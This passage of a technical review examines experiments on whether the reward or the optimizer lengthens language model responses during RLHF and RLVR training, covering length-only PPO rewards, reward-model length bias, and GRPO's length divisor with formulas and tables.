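# Experiments that test whether the reward or the optimizer makes responses longer in language model training

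## How training can make responses longer, and what an experiment must separate

Reinforcement learning is a late stage of language model training. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a scoring procedure assigns each response a number, the reward, and an update rule adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. In many training runs the responses also grow longer, sometimes several times longer. The reward may cause this by favouring long responses directly or by favouring a property that correlates with length. The way the update rule turns rewards into weight changes may also favour long responses by itself.

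Responses grow longer in two kinds of training. One is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers first fine-tune a model on example responses to produce a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. They then train it further against a reward model, a second network that has learned from pairs of responses which one people prefer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured the change in length on three datasets with 7-billion-parameter Llama models. Mean length rose from 100 tokens (words or word fragments) to 230 on WebGPT, a set of questions that call for long answers. It rose from 203 to 257 on technical questions from Stack Exchange and from 59 to 94 on RLCD, a dialogue dataset. Earlier researchers had seen the same growth and mostly dismissed it as an artifact of the training algorithm, in effect attributing it to the update rule.

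The other setting is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a rule checks the final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on mathematics, code and logic problems. The reward depended only on correct answers and a required format. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, while responses lengthened steadily, into the thousands of tokens. The DeepSeek team attributed the lengthening to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", meaning that the model learned to reason at greater length because longer reasoning works. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, replied that a bias in the loss formula may explain some of the lengthening.

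RLVR does not always make responses longer. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response length of two models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, fell during training. An explanation of how training changes length therefore has to account for the direction of the change as well as its size.

### From a sampled response to a weight update

A language model writes a response one token at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far, and the sampling program draws one. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities the policy, $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The response ends when the program draws a special end-of-response token or reaches the token limit. The probability of drawing this token is usually small at each position, and lowering it makes responses longer,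 up to the limit.

The reward normally arrives once, after the last token. A raw reward is a poor guide to what should change, since a middling score may be excellent on a hard prompt and bad on an easy one. Algorithms therefore compute an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a response did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in RLHF, trains a value model to predict the eventual reward from a partial response, and derives a separate advantage for each token from the errors in those predictions. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, needs no value model. It samples $G$ responses to the same prompt, with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, and gives every token of response $i$ the advantage

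$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question. If 4 of them earn a reward of 1 and 12 earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58.

The weight update then has the form

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_i \sum_{t=1}^{n_i} A_{i,t}\; w_{i,t}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t}),$$

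where $x$ is the prompt, $y_{i,t}$ is token $t$ of response $i$, and $n_i$ is the length of that response. The gradient is the direction in which the weights must move to make the token more probable. A positive advantage moves them that way and a negative advantage moves them back. The factor $w_{i,t}$ holds the rest: a correction for responses drawn from a slightly older version of the policy, a clipping switch, and the number by which the algorithm divides the summed token terms. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, put PPO, GRPO and many of their descendants into this common form and compare them by the coefficient in front of the gradient.

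Each term of the sum changes the probability of more than one token. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) shows that raising the probability of the sampled token lowers the probability of all the others, and lowering it raises the others in proportion to the probabilities they already had. So when a response has a positive advantage, training on each token other than the end-of-response token makes the model slightly less likely to end the response at that position.

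A deliberately crude policy shows how length enters. Suppose it ends the response with the same probability $p$ at every position, so that the mean length is $1/p$, and suppose training can change only the logit $z$ behind $p$ (the raw score that the model converts into a probability). A response of $n$ tokens, end token included, has log-probability $(n-1)\log(1-p)+\log p$. Its derivative with respect to $z$ is $1-np$, so with one weight $w_i$ per response the update is

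$$\Delta z \;\propto\; \sum_i A_i\, w_i\,(1-n_i p).$$

GRPO advantages sum to zero within a group, so with equal weights the expression reduces to $-p\sum_i A_i n_i$, and responses get longer exactly when advantage correlates positively with length. Suppose $p=0.01$ and a group has three responses of 50, 100 and 150 tokens, of which only the middle one is correct. Their advantages are −0.71, +1.41 and −0.71. Advantage and length are uncorrelated, so with equal weights $z$ does not change. With the same rewards, dividing each response's terms by its length makes the sum about −0.005. Ending then becomes less likely and responses get longer, because each token in the short wrong answer now has three times the weight of each token in the long wrong one.

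"Optimizer" here means this whole rule for turning rewards into weight changes: the advantage estimate, the loss formula with its divisor, the clipping, and the KL penalty. Engineers often use the word more narrowly, for the gradient-descent routine alone. The KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the SFT model, and counting it as part of the optimizer is a convention. In the PPO runs of Singhal and colleagues the penalty sits inside the reward,

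$$R_{\text{ppo}}(x,y) = R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{SFT}}\big),$$

whereas GRPO subtracts it as a separate term of the objective. If its place in the code decided the matter, the same constraint would belong to the reward in one algorithm and to the optimizer in the other. A reader who prefers the opposite convention will have to relabel some results, though no measurement changes.

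### Four routes to longer responses

*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the causes of length change into three groups: rewards that explicitly depend on length, rewards for correctness that indirectly affect length, and the loss. A fourth possible cause is the side effects of other training settings.

The reward can score a longer response higher than a shorter one of the same quality. Designers sometimes include a term that does this deliberately. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compares three reward configurations. Length stayed within a narrow band under the full reward, grew without bound once the researchers removed its length penalty, and fell to nearly nothing under plain GRPO. A learned reward model can also favor length without anyone intending it, if the preferred responses in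 its training pairs tend to be longer. To guard against this, DeepSeek kept preferred and rejected responses at comparable lengths when it trained a helpfulness reward model for DeepSeek-R1.

Training can also make responses longer because extra steps help the model answer correctly, even if the reward counts only correctness. DeepSeek gives this explanation for R1-Zero's longer responses, but the evidence for it is easy to misread. In *SortedRL* (2026), length and performance rose together over training, although longer responses tended to score lower across neighbouring batches. Harder problems alone would produce the second pattern, because they lead to long attempts and many failures. Neither correlation shows whether longer responses to the same prompt succeed more often, which is what matters for GRPO.

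Rewarding correctness can lengthen responses even before long ones begin to succeed. *e3* (2025) describes a simplified model in which a policy keeps making short, wrong attempts. Negative advantages lower its probability of stopping, so each response contains more attempts until a correct answer becomes reasonably likely. Length then falls again.

The loss can weight each token by the length of its response. Responses in one run can range from a few dozen tokens to several thousand, and *VL Norm* (2025) finds that the variance of a response's gradient, before any division, grows in proportion to the response's length. This gives developers a reason to divide the loss by some length. Standard GRPO divides by the response's own length, which reduces the per-token penalty on long wrong answers. A variant called DAPO divides by the token count of the whole batch, and Liu, Chen and colleagues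 divide by a constant.

The remaining route runs through side effects, and each works differently.

- Clipping stops an update once a token's probability has moved too far, typically by 20% of its old value. A token at 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can never reach it. The end-of-response token is rare at most positions, so the limit binds early when training tries to make stopping more likely there.
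- The KL penalty in PPO accumulates token by token, so a long response tends to pay more of it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives this as a reason why PPO may hold length down. When Singhal and colleagues tripled $\lambda$ from 0.04 to 0.12, mean length on WebGPT came out at 120 tokens instead of 230, still above the SFT model's 100. On the dialogue data it hardly moved (97 against 94).
- A value model has trouble predicting the final reward from half a response, the more so when the second half may revise the first. PPO has a setting, also written $\lambda$ but unrelated to the KL coefficient, that controls how far the final reward reaches back. At the common value of 0.95, the prediction error at the last token enters the advantage of a token 100 positions earlier with a weight of $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The value model's own guesses supply nearly all the rest, and if their errors vary with position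 they can favour stopping or continuing for no reason found in the reward.
- The token limit cuts off responses before they reach an answer, and a missing answer earns no accuracy reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* suggests that its models may have gained from shorter responses because these fit within the budget. DeepSeek doubled R1-Zero's limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and performance jumped.

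The developers had changed a setting just before that jump, which casts doubt on the claim that adaptation alone made R1-Zero's responses longer. The jump doesn't show what caused the steady increase before it.

### What a control can establish

A control is a second training run that changes one component of the first and keeps everything else fixed, including the starting model, the prompts, the token limit and the number of updates. The experimenter then compares response length between the two runs. Comparisons from working training pipelines rarely meet this standard. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) first trained a trillion-parameter model without dividing the loss by response length, to encourage long responses. In the next stage, they divided each response's loss by its length because they expected length to grow without bound otherwise. Between the stages, they also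 restarted from a model fine-tuned on shortened solutions and dropped the KL penalty, so any of the three changes could have affected length after the switch.

A component is sufficient for growth if adding it makes responses longer, and necessary if removing it stops the growth. Even a clean control tests only one of these. PPO with a reward that counts only tokens can show that rewarding length is sufficient. It cannot show that ordinary reward models lengthen responses in the same way, or that growth would end if they stopped rewarding length. A run without the length divisor tests whether the divisor is necessary. If responses still get longer, something else was sufficient. Both kinds of result apply only to the model, data and settings tested, because a component can be necessary in one setup but not in another.

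*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tests which updates lengthen responses on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers into a target number. Dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, made responses lengthen faster than training without that division. The researchers then kept the division but trained once on only negative advantages and once on only positive advantages. Responses in the negative-only run lengthened as they did in the full run, while the positive-only run behaved like training without the division. In this setup, negative updates were both sufficient and necessary for the early surge in length, and the researchers call them its sole cause. This does not show that the optimizer rather than the reward caused the surge, because a negative advantage depends on both a low reward and the baseline that the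 optimizer subtracts from it.

### Why the shares need not add up

The update formula multiplies the advantage by the weight, so the effect of a change in the loss on response length can depend on the pattern of advantages the reward produces. Statisticians call this an interaction. To detect one, an experimenter needs all four combinations of two rewards and two losses. The mean lengths below, in tokens at the end of training, are invented.

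| | Loss divided by a constant | Loss divided by each response's own length |
|---|---|---|
| Reward indifferent to length | 300 | 400 |
| Reward that pays for length | 500 | 1,000 |

Length rises by 700 tokens from the top left to the bottom right. If the reward is changed first, it accounts for 200 of them (29%) and the loss accounts for the other 500. If the loss is changed first, it accounts for 100 and the reward accounts for the other 600 (86%). Both calculations are correct. They differ because the separate effects of 200 and 100 add up to only 300 tokens. The other 400 appear only when both changes are present, so they can't be attributed to either change alone. Averaging over the two orders would attribute 57% of the increase to the reward, but that is a convention, and the figure would change with a different pair of rewards.

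Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. If the bottom right cell were 667, the loss would add 100 tokens in one row and 167 in the other, which is an interaction in tokens. But it would multiply length by 4/3 in both rows, so there would be no interaction in ratios.

Such interactions occur in real training, though the clearest case among controlled runs is between the reward and the prompts, not the reward and the loss. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) used the same PPO objective and trained on 5,000 prompts in each run, varying only the source of the prompts and what scored the responses. They measured conversational quality by a length-adjusted win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response. Replacing the answer checker with a reward model added 4.4 points when the training prompts were mathematics problems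 and 12.7 points when they were questions from many fields. Length also depended on the combination of reward and prompts. Under the reward model, models trained on more open-ended prompts gave longer chat responses.

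## Training with a reward that counts only length

If rewarding length is enough to make responses longer, a reward that measures only length should lengthen them. Singhal and colleagues tested this in 2023 by keeping PPO and replacing the learned reward model with a token count. They did so in the same study that measured how far PPO lengthened responses on WebGPT, Stack Exchange and RLCD. They also wanted to know how much of RLHF's gain in win rate the token count could reproduce. The experiment is still the most direct of its kind, although its models and judges are now several generations old.

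### The 2023 experiment

The researchers trained public SFT models built on Llama with the PPO code in TRL, an open-source library from Hugging Face, usually for 150 to 200 steps of 64 responses each. To save memory, they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they ran standard PPO against reward models trained on three sets of preference pairs. People labelled the 19,600 WebGPT pairs, and upvotes determined the preferred response in each of the 100,000 Stack pairs. A language model wrote both responses in each of the 40,000 RLCD pairs, with one prompt encouraging helpfulness and the other discouraging it. Twelve simulated annotators, all built on OpenAI models, then compared each policy's responses with the SFT model's on 500 held-out prompts per dataset.

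The length-only reward was

$$R^*(y) = 1-\left|\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{L}-1\right|,$$

with a target $L$ of 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. It rises in a straight line from 0 for an empty response to 1 at the target, then falls at the same rate, so it does not favour length without limit. In training, however, the researchers cut responses off at 156 tokens on WebGPT and RLCD and at 256 on Stack. The falling side therefore never came into play on WebGPT. It barely mattered on Stack, where a response at the limit still earns 0.98. Only on RLCD could a response lose much by overshooting, since 156 tokens earn 0.70 there.

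The table gives mean length in tokens and win rate over the SFT model. For "Longest of 8", the researchers sampled eight responses from the SFT model without further training and kept the longest.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Standard PPO | 230, 58% | 257, 58% | 94, 63% |
| Length-only PPO | 118, 56% | 252, 59% | 98, 64% |
| Length-only PPO without KL penalty | 167, 53% | 248, 58% | 163, 51% |
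| Longest of 8 | 141, 48% | 249, 57% | 117, 52% |

Rewarding only length made responses longer on all three datasets, as expected. Surprisingly, it also produced win rates within two points of those from a trained reward model on each dataset, even though the length reward contains no information about content.

With 500 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points. Gaps of one or two points could easily be due to chance, but a true gap of five points would also be hard to rule out, so the policies are close but have not been shown to be equal. These win rates measure each policy against the SFT model, and the study reports no direct comparison between the length-only policy and standard PPO.

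### Whether length explains the win rates

Singhal and colleagues concluded that the improvements from RLHF are largely based on length, but their WebGPT result fits this conclusion less well than it first appears to. Standard PPO lengthened responses from the SFT model's 100 tokens to 230 and raised the win rate by 8 points. Length-only PPO added just 18 tokens and raised the win rate by 6 points. If win rate rose in proportion to added length, 18 extra tokens would have raised it by only about one point.

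The longest of eight SFT responses, at 141 tokens, won 48% of comparisons, slightly fewer than it lost, and did worse than the length-only policy at 118 tokens. This counts against the possibility that the first few extra tokens matter most. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a measurement in which the relation between a reward model's scores and length flattens beyond roughly 100 tokens, but if the simulated annotators had a similar curve, the longest of eight should have done at least as well as the length-only policy.

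The same baseline helps test the objection that the annotators simply favour long responses. On RLCD, the longest-of-8 responses averaged 19 tokens more than those of the length-only policy but won 52% of comparisons, compared with 64% for the policy. If the annotators had judged by length alone, the longest-of-8 responses would have won more often. On Stack, the baseline cannot rule out this objection. The researchers limited test responses to 256 tokens, and all four alternatives to the SFT model averaged between 248 and 257, so most of their responses must have run into the limit. The longest-of-8 responses won 57% of comparisons there, so a preference for length could account for nearly the whole gain.

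Even on WebGPT and RLCD, the baseline refutes only the crude version of the objection. The longest of eight samples is an outlier, and it is sometimes long because the model rambled or repeated itself. An annotator might mark down rambling and still favour a response padded with plausible detail. Ruling that out requires comparing responses of equal length and ordinary quality.

Token count alone cannot explain the difference between the length-only policy and the longer selected responses, and the researchers suspect the KL penalty. Repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model and so incurs a large penalty, which may push the policy to lengthen responses with description instead. On RLCD, removing the penalty lowered the win rate from 64% to 51%, but it also raised mean length from 98 to 163 tokens, so the two runs differ in length as well as style. A run without the penalty but with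 responses of about 98 tokens would separate the effects of length and style.

There is a theoretical difficulty with this explanation. For any reward $R$ and KL coefficient $\lambda$, the policy that maximizes the penalized reward is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

If $R$ depends only on length, the optimal policy keeps the SFT model's relative probabilities for responses of equal length to the same prompt. Perfect optimization would therefore change the lengths of responses but not their quality at any given length. If $\lambda$ stayed at its standard value of 0.04, the optimum on WebGPT would multiply the odds of a 156-token response against a 100-token one by $e^{(56/156)/0.04}$, or about 7,900. Responses of around 141 tokens are common enough under the SFT model to appear among eight samples, so the optimal policy would average close to 156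 tokens. The trained policy averaged only 118, far from that optimum. Whatever made its responses better than the selected ones probably came from the path PPO took in its 150 to 200 steps, which the length-only reward does not determine.

Training for length reproduced most of the gain. The longer responses do not explain the gain on WebGPT, and they explain it only partly, if at all, on RLCD. The experiment also does not show how PPO would have changed length under a reward that did not depend on length.

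### Changing PPO and changing the reward model

To find the source of the growth under ordinary reward models, Singhal and colleagues changed one part of the pipeline at a time. Tripling the KL coefficient was one of four changes they made on the PPO side. Another rescaled each reward by a moving average and standard deviation. They also replaced responses above a length threshold with others from the batch, so that no update encouraged long ones. The last change added a penalty,

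$$R' = R + \left(1-\frac{\mathrm{len}(y)}{N}\right)\sigma,$$

where $N$ is roughly the SFT model's mean length and $\sigma$ a moving average of the rewards' standard deviation. The researchers group this penalty with the PPO changes, but it alters the score itself and so is really a change of reward.

Responses remained longer than the SFT model's in every run that trained successfully. On WebGPT, they ended at 128 tokens with rescaled rewards and 127 with long responses omitted, close to the 120 under the higher KL coefficient. On RLCD, they ended at 82 tokens with rescaling and 72 with the length penalty, compared with 59 for the SFT model. The penalty worked only on RLCD, because the reward did not rise during training on the other datasets. The researchers interpreted the remaining growth as evidence that PPO was not the main cause of the longer responses.

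That reading does not account for how much of the growth disappeared. The higher KL coefficient removed 110 of the 130 tokens (85%) that standard PPO had added on WebGPT, so the KL penalty can hardly be irrelevant to the growth. However, all four changes also lowered the reward that training reached, so some of these policies may have stayed short because they had changed less in every respect.

Always choosing the longer response agrees with the preference labels on 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. To balance the data, the researchers grouped pairs by the size of their length difference, in steps of ten tokens, and discarded pairs until the preferred response was longer as often as it was shorter in every group. They also tried "random pairing", which added pairs in which a response to the right prompt, even a rejected one, was preferred to a good response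 to a different prompt. A third treatment, "low-confidence pairs", kept about half the data, chosen by how confidently an earlier reward model had scored each pair. Each correlation below was computed among eight responses to the same prompt, then averaged over prompts.

| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Correlation of reward with length | Length after PPO | Win rate over standard PPO |
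|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, standard | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | no result | no result |
| WebGPT, random pairing | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| WebGPT, low-confidence pairs | 58.8% | 0.67 | 141 | 44% |
| Stack, standard | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, random pairing | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| Stack, low-confidence pairs | 59.5% | 0.31 | 244 | 44% |
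| RLCD, standard | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, random pairing | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |
| RLCD, low-confidence pairs | 77.2% | 0.57 | 97 | 50% |

On Stack, the SFT model averaged 203 tokens. PPO added 54 tokens with the standard reward model and removed 55 with the balanced one, although the two runs differed only in the data behind the reward. If PPO had a strong tendency to lengthen responses whatever the reward, responses should have grown longer with the balanced reward model too. Annotators preferred the shorter responses to those of standard PPO in 57% of comparisons, so the reduction in length did not lower quality, at least by their judgment.

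An experiment in the study's appendix supports this. The researchers trained a reward model for harmlessness, whose scores correlated with length at about −0.3 because refusals are short and safe. PPO with this reward did not lengthen responses once training converged. They also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without PPO or a separate reward model. Length still rose, from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. Responses can therefore grow on these data without PPO's value model or clipping. DPO is an imperfect control, though, because its loss sums log-probabilities over whole responses, which may itself favour length.

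The Stack result comes from one run, and a larger effect of the reward could mask a small push from PPO towards longer responses. On WebGPT, random pairing removed 91 of the 130 added tokens and the higher KL coefficient removed 110. These reductions add up to 201 tokens, more than the total growth, so the researchers' description of the reward model as "the dominant source" is hard to defend as a claim about its share of the growth.

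### Why balancing failed on RLCD

Balancing the RLCD pairs lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, perhaps because a small number of easy pairs had taught the reward model to favour length. The researchers trained each reward model for several epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the margin by which it scored the preferred response above the rejected one. For most pairs the margin stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. In most of the pairs with large positive margins, the preferred response was longer. When the model confidently scored the rejected response higher, that response was usually the longer one.

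Suppose a balanced dataset has 100 easy pairs in which the longer response wins and 100 hard pairs in which the shorter one wins. A reward model that learns only from the easy pairs will favour long responses, although length predicts nothing in the dataset as a whole. RLCD may make this worse because its prompts for helpful and unhelpful responses probably produce differences in detail as well as length. A reward model that learns to favour detail will still tend to score longer responses higher, and some of that tendency is legitimate. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that part of any correlation between reward and length reflects real information in the longer response, so no method should aim to remove the whole correlation.

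The correlation is also a poor predictor of how long responses become. On RLCD, random pairing reduced it from 0.67 to 0.43, yet responses after PPO were longer than under the standard reward model. On WebGPT, training on low-confidence pairs hardly changed the correlation but removed most of the growth in length. Some discrepancy is expected because, in the simple stopping model with equal weights, the correlation determines only the direction of GRPO's first update, whose size also depends on how widely lengths vary. PPO calculates advantages with a different formula. For both algorithms, the correlation describes responses from the starting policy, and training soon produces responses longer than any of those.

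### Length under later reward models

Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length from reward models, with mixed results. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school mathematics. For each problem they generated an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171 words and a padded version of the correct one of 477 words. An older reward model, based on the DeBERTa network, chose the correct answer no more often than chance when lengths were similar, but usually chose it when it was padded. Several newer models were instead more likely to prefer the wrong answer when the correct one was padded, apparently because their developers had curated the training data to discourage verbosity.

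*PIKA* (2025), which presents a synthetic dataset for post-training, reports a correlation of 0.31 between reward and length over 5,000 prompts with five candidate responses each. The longest candidate scored highest on 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The paper concludes that length does not dominate the scores, which seems fair. But the correlation is pooled over all prompts, and some prompts call for longer answers than others, so it is a poor measure of how strongly the reward favors longer responses to the same prompt.

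A moderate preference can still have large effects under training. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, mean length doubled from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. The researchers then multiplied each reward by

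$$\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell},$$

where $\ell$ is the response's length and $\bar\ell$ the average in its group. At $\alpha=0.33$, a response of average length keeps 75% of its reward and one twice as long keeps 60%. With this factor the model averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on the benchmark, against 90.6 for ordinary GRPO. The extra thousand tokens were evidently unnecessary for the score. What caused them is less clear, because a penalty on length would also counteract a push from the optimizer.

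Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used the same reward model and saw far less growth. They trained Qwen3-4B with GSPO, a relative of GRPO that computes its clipping ratio for a whole response instead of for each token. Mean length over three benchmarks rose 11%, from 3,792 tokens to 4,207, while Li and colleagues found that GRPO doubled the length of a model of the same size and family. This comparison does not isolate the effect of the optimizer, because the two experiments also used different training prompts and benchmarks. In addition, Weng, Bi and colleagues counted the model's thinking tokens along with its answers, while Li and colleagues trained a version that does not think before answering.

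Weng and colleagues also changed the reward while keeping GSPO and the prompts. In one run, they replaced the reward model with a language model that scored responses against written criteria, and in another with a language model that gave a single overall score. Mean lengths were 4,125 and 4,248 tokens, compared with 4,207 under the reward model, all within 3% of each other. Creative-writing scores differed more, at 28.9 with the written criteria, 23.5 with the single overall score and 48.2 with the reward model. Either the three rewards favoured longer responses to a similar degree, or most of the 11% had another source. The experiment had no run with a reward unaffected by length, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

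When a model reasons before it answers, the reward model may leave most of the text unscored. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), a technical report from the chip company NVIDIA, reports that responses grew rapidly during RLHF, mostly in the reasoning trace, although the reward model scored only the final answer. A preference for long answers cannot directly explain growth in text that the reward model does not score. Longer reasoning may have led to better answers, or the optimizer may have contributed. Reward models can still favor longer final answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes subtracting a linear length penalty from the reward to offset its reward model's preference for longer responses.

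Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) give a cleaner comparison of rewards in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*. Their reward is a small classifier that distinguishes expert demonstrations from the policy's own responses by eight features, one of which is the token count. They trained it once for adult readers and once for children, and used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B from an SFT model. When they froze the classifier after fitting it once, mean length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. When they kept refitting it to the policy's latest responses, length stayed near 648. Both runs used the same optimizer, features and starting model, so the optimizer alone could not have caused the difference.

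The coefficients of both frozen classifiers favor longer responses. With $\ell$ as the token count divided by 2,048, the classifier for adults adds $2.57\ell + 2.75\ell^2$ to the log-odds that a response is an expert's, and the one for children adds $3.75\ell + 0.88\ell^2$. If the other features and their interactions with length stay fixed, going from 574 to 1,480 tokens raises the log-odds by 2.4 for adults and 2.0 for children, which multiplies the odds by about 11 and 8. Training from the original instruction-tuned model did not show the same large divergence between frozen and refitted rewards, so the starting point also mattered.

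In this experiment, the longer responses were worse. The SFT model beat the original instruction-tuned model in 79.0% of comparisons that had a winner. The win rate was 58.1% after training with the frozen reward and 85.8% after training with the refitted reward. Wiliński and colleagues also used a KL penalty, so the penalty does not guarantee that a policy rewarded for length will do well with a judge. The length-only policies from 2023 may have avoided this failure because their targets were 120 to 250 tokens.

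### Later experiments close to the length-only run

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the length-only PPO run, either in RLHF or with verifiable rewards, though several have run similar experiments. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) adds a length term to the reward or subtracts one, depending on whether long or short responses to a question are more often correct. Where long responses do better, a response earns its length as a fraction of the maximum, plus 1 if it is correct. Correctness therefore still counts, although a wrong answer of maximum length earns as much as a correct answer of almost no length.

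*ShorterBetter* (2025) comes closest to a pure length reward, though it trains for shorter responses rather than longer ones. In one ablation, the researchers dropped the correctness term and used the length of the shortest response in each group as the target. Training collapsed within 100 steps. In another, also without the correctness term, they took the target from the shortest correct response when the group had one. Training continued, but accuracy swung widely. The reward formula in this second ablation measured only distance from a target length, but the reward still depended on correctness because correct responses were used to set the target.

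The fullest comparison with verifiable rewards comes from Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on competition-style problems under three rewards. One checked the final answer. Another checked only that the response contained a well-formed mathematical expression in the required box. The last added a length term to this format check and never consulted the correct answer. With $x$ as length divided by the maximum, the length term was

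$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & x\le p,\\[2mm] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2, & x>p,\end{cases}$$

which peaks at $x=p$, by default half the maximum, and falls to −1 at the limit. Like the 2023 reward it has a target, but it punishes overshooting more heavily, and a response with the wrong format could never earn more than 0.

During the first 30 steps, responses became shorter under all three rewards. They then lengthened only under the reward with the length term, by an average of 14.0% in the later part of training. Under the other two, they kept getting shorter except for a brief period of longer reasoning. Changing the target length also had the effect the formula predicts. Responses quickly approached the maximum length when the length term peaked there, and shrank throughout training when it peaked at a tenth of the maximum. For this model and these settings,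 GRPO did not lengthen responses by itself, and a reward for length was enough to make them grow. The researchers also turned off clipping in one run to test whether clipping caused the accuracy gain. Average accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 56.8% with clipping, so most of the gain did not depend on it.

The model trained with the length-only reward averaged 56.8% over three benchmarks, compared with 36.6% for the untrained model, 51.6% for the format reward and 53.0% for the reward that checked answers. As in the 2023 study, a reward that ignores content matched the intended one. Format learning accounts for most of the 20.2-point gain, since the format reward alone produced 15.0 points. The 3.8-point lead over the answer-checking reward is uncertain, because 2.2 points of it come from two more correct answers on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. On three of the five other models,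 the answer-checking reward scored higher than the length-only reward, by between 1.1 and 3.0 points.

Xin and colleagues attribute the match to abilities the model already had. When they sampled 64 responses per problem, the share of MATH500 problems with at least one correct response was 94.0% before training and between 94.0% and 94.4% after it, whatever the reward. They did not train with the length term alone, so their results don't show whether length would have helped without the format check, which ruled out the worst responses.

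## Replacing the length divisor in GRPO

The length-only runs changed the reward and kept the optimizer. In March 2025, Liu and colleagues instead kept a reward for correct answers and replaced the length divisor in GRPO's loss with a constant. They argued that the divisor makes wrong answers grow longer during training, whether or not the extra text helps. They called their variant Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right").

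### How the divisor weights tokens

The goal of training is a higher expected reward. The gradient of that quantity is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[R]=\mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{|o|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_t\mid q,o_{<t})\Big],$$

where $q$ is the question, $o$ the response, $|o|$ its length in tokens and $b$ a baseline. Subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the response leaves the expectation unchanged. GRPO uses the group's mean reward as $b$. That mean includes the response itself, but Liu and colleagues show that this only rescales the result: multiplying $R-b$ by $G/(G-1)$ gives the difference between the response's reward and the mean of the others.

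This gradient gives every token's term the same weight, without dividing by the response length $|o|$, so a long response contributes more terms than a short one with no reduction in their weight. GRPO instead gives each token the weight $A/|o|$.

If only one of four responses in a group is correct, it gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The table shows what wrong responses of three lengths receive with GRPO's divisor and with a constant divisor of 1,000. Both versions keep GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so only the length divisor differs.

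| Length of wrong answer | Per token, own length | Per token, constant | Whole response, own length | Whole response, constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.0058 | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.06 |
| 200 | −0.0029 | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.12 |
| 400 | −0.0014 | −0.00058 | −0.58 | −0.23 |

With the divisor, each token of the shortest wrong answer gets four times the penalty of each token of the longest. The same ratio favours brevity among correct answers, because each token in a 100-token answer is reinforced four times as strongly as each token in a 400-token answer.

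An altered reward would have the same effect. On the first update after sampling, GRPO's gradient is the one that a loss without a divisor would produce from the reward

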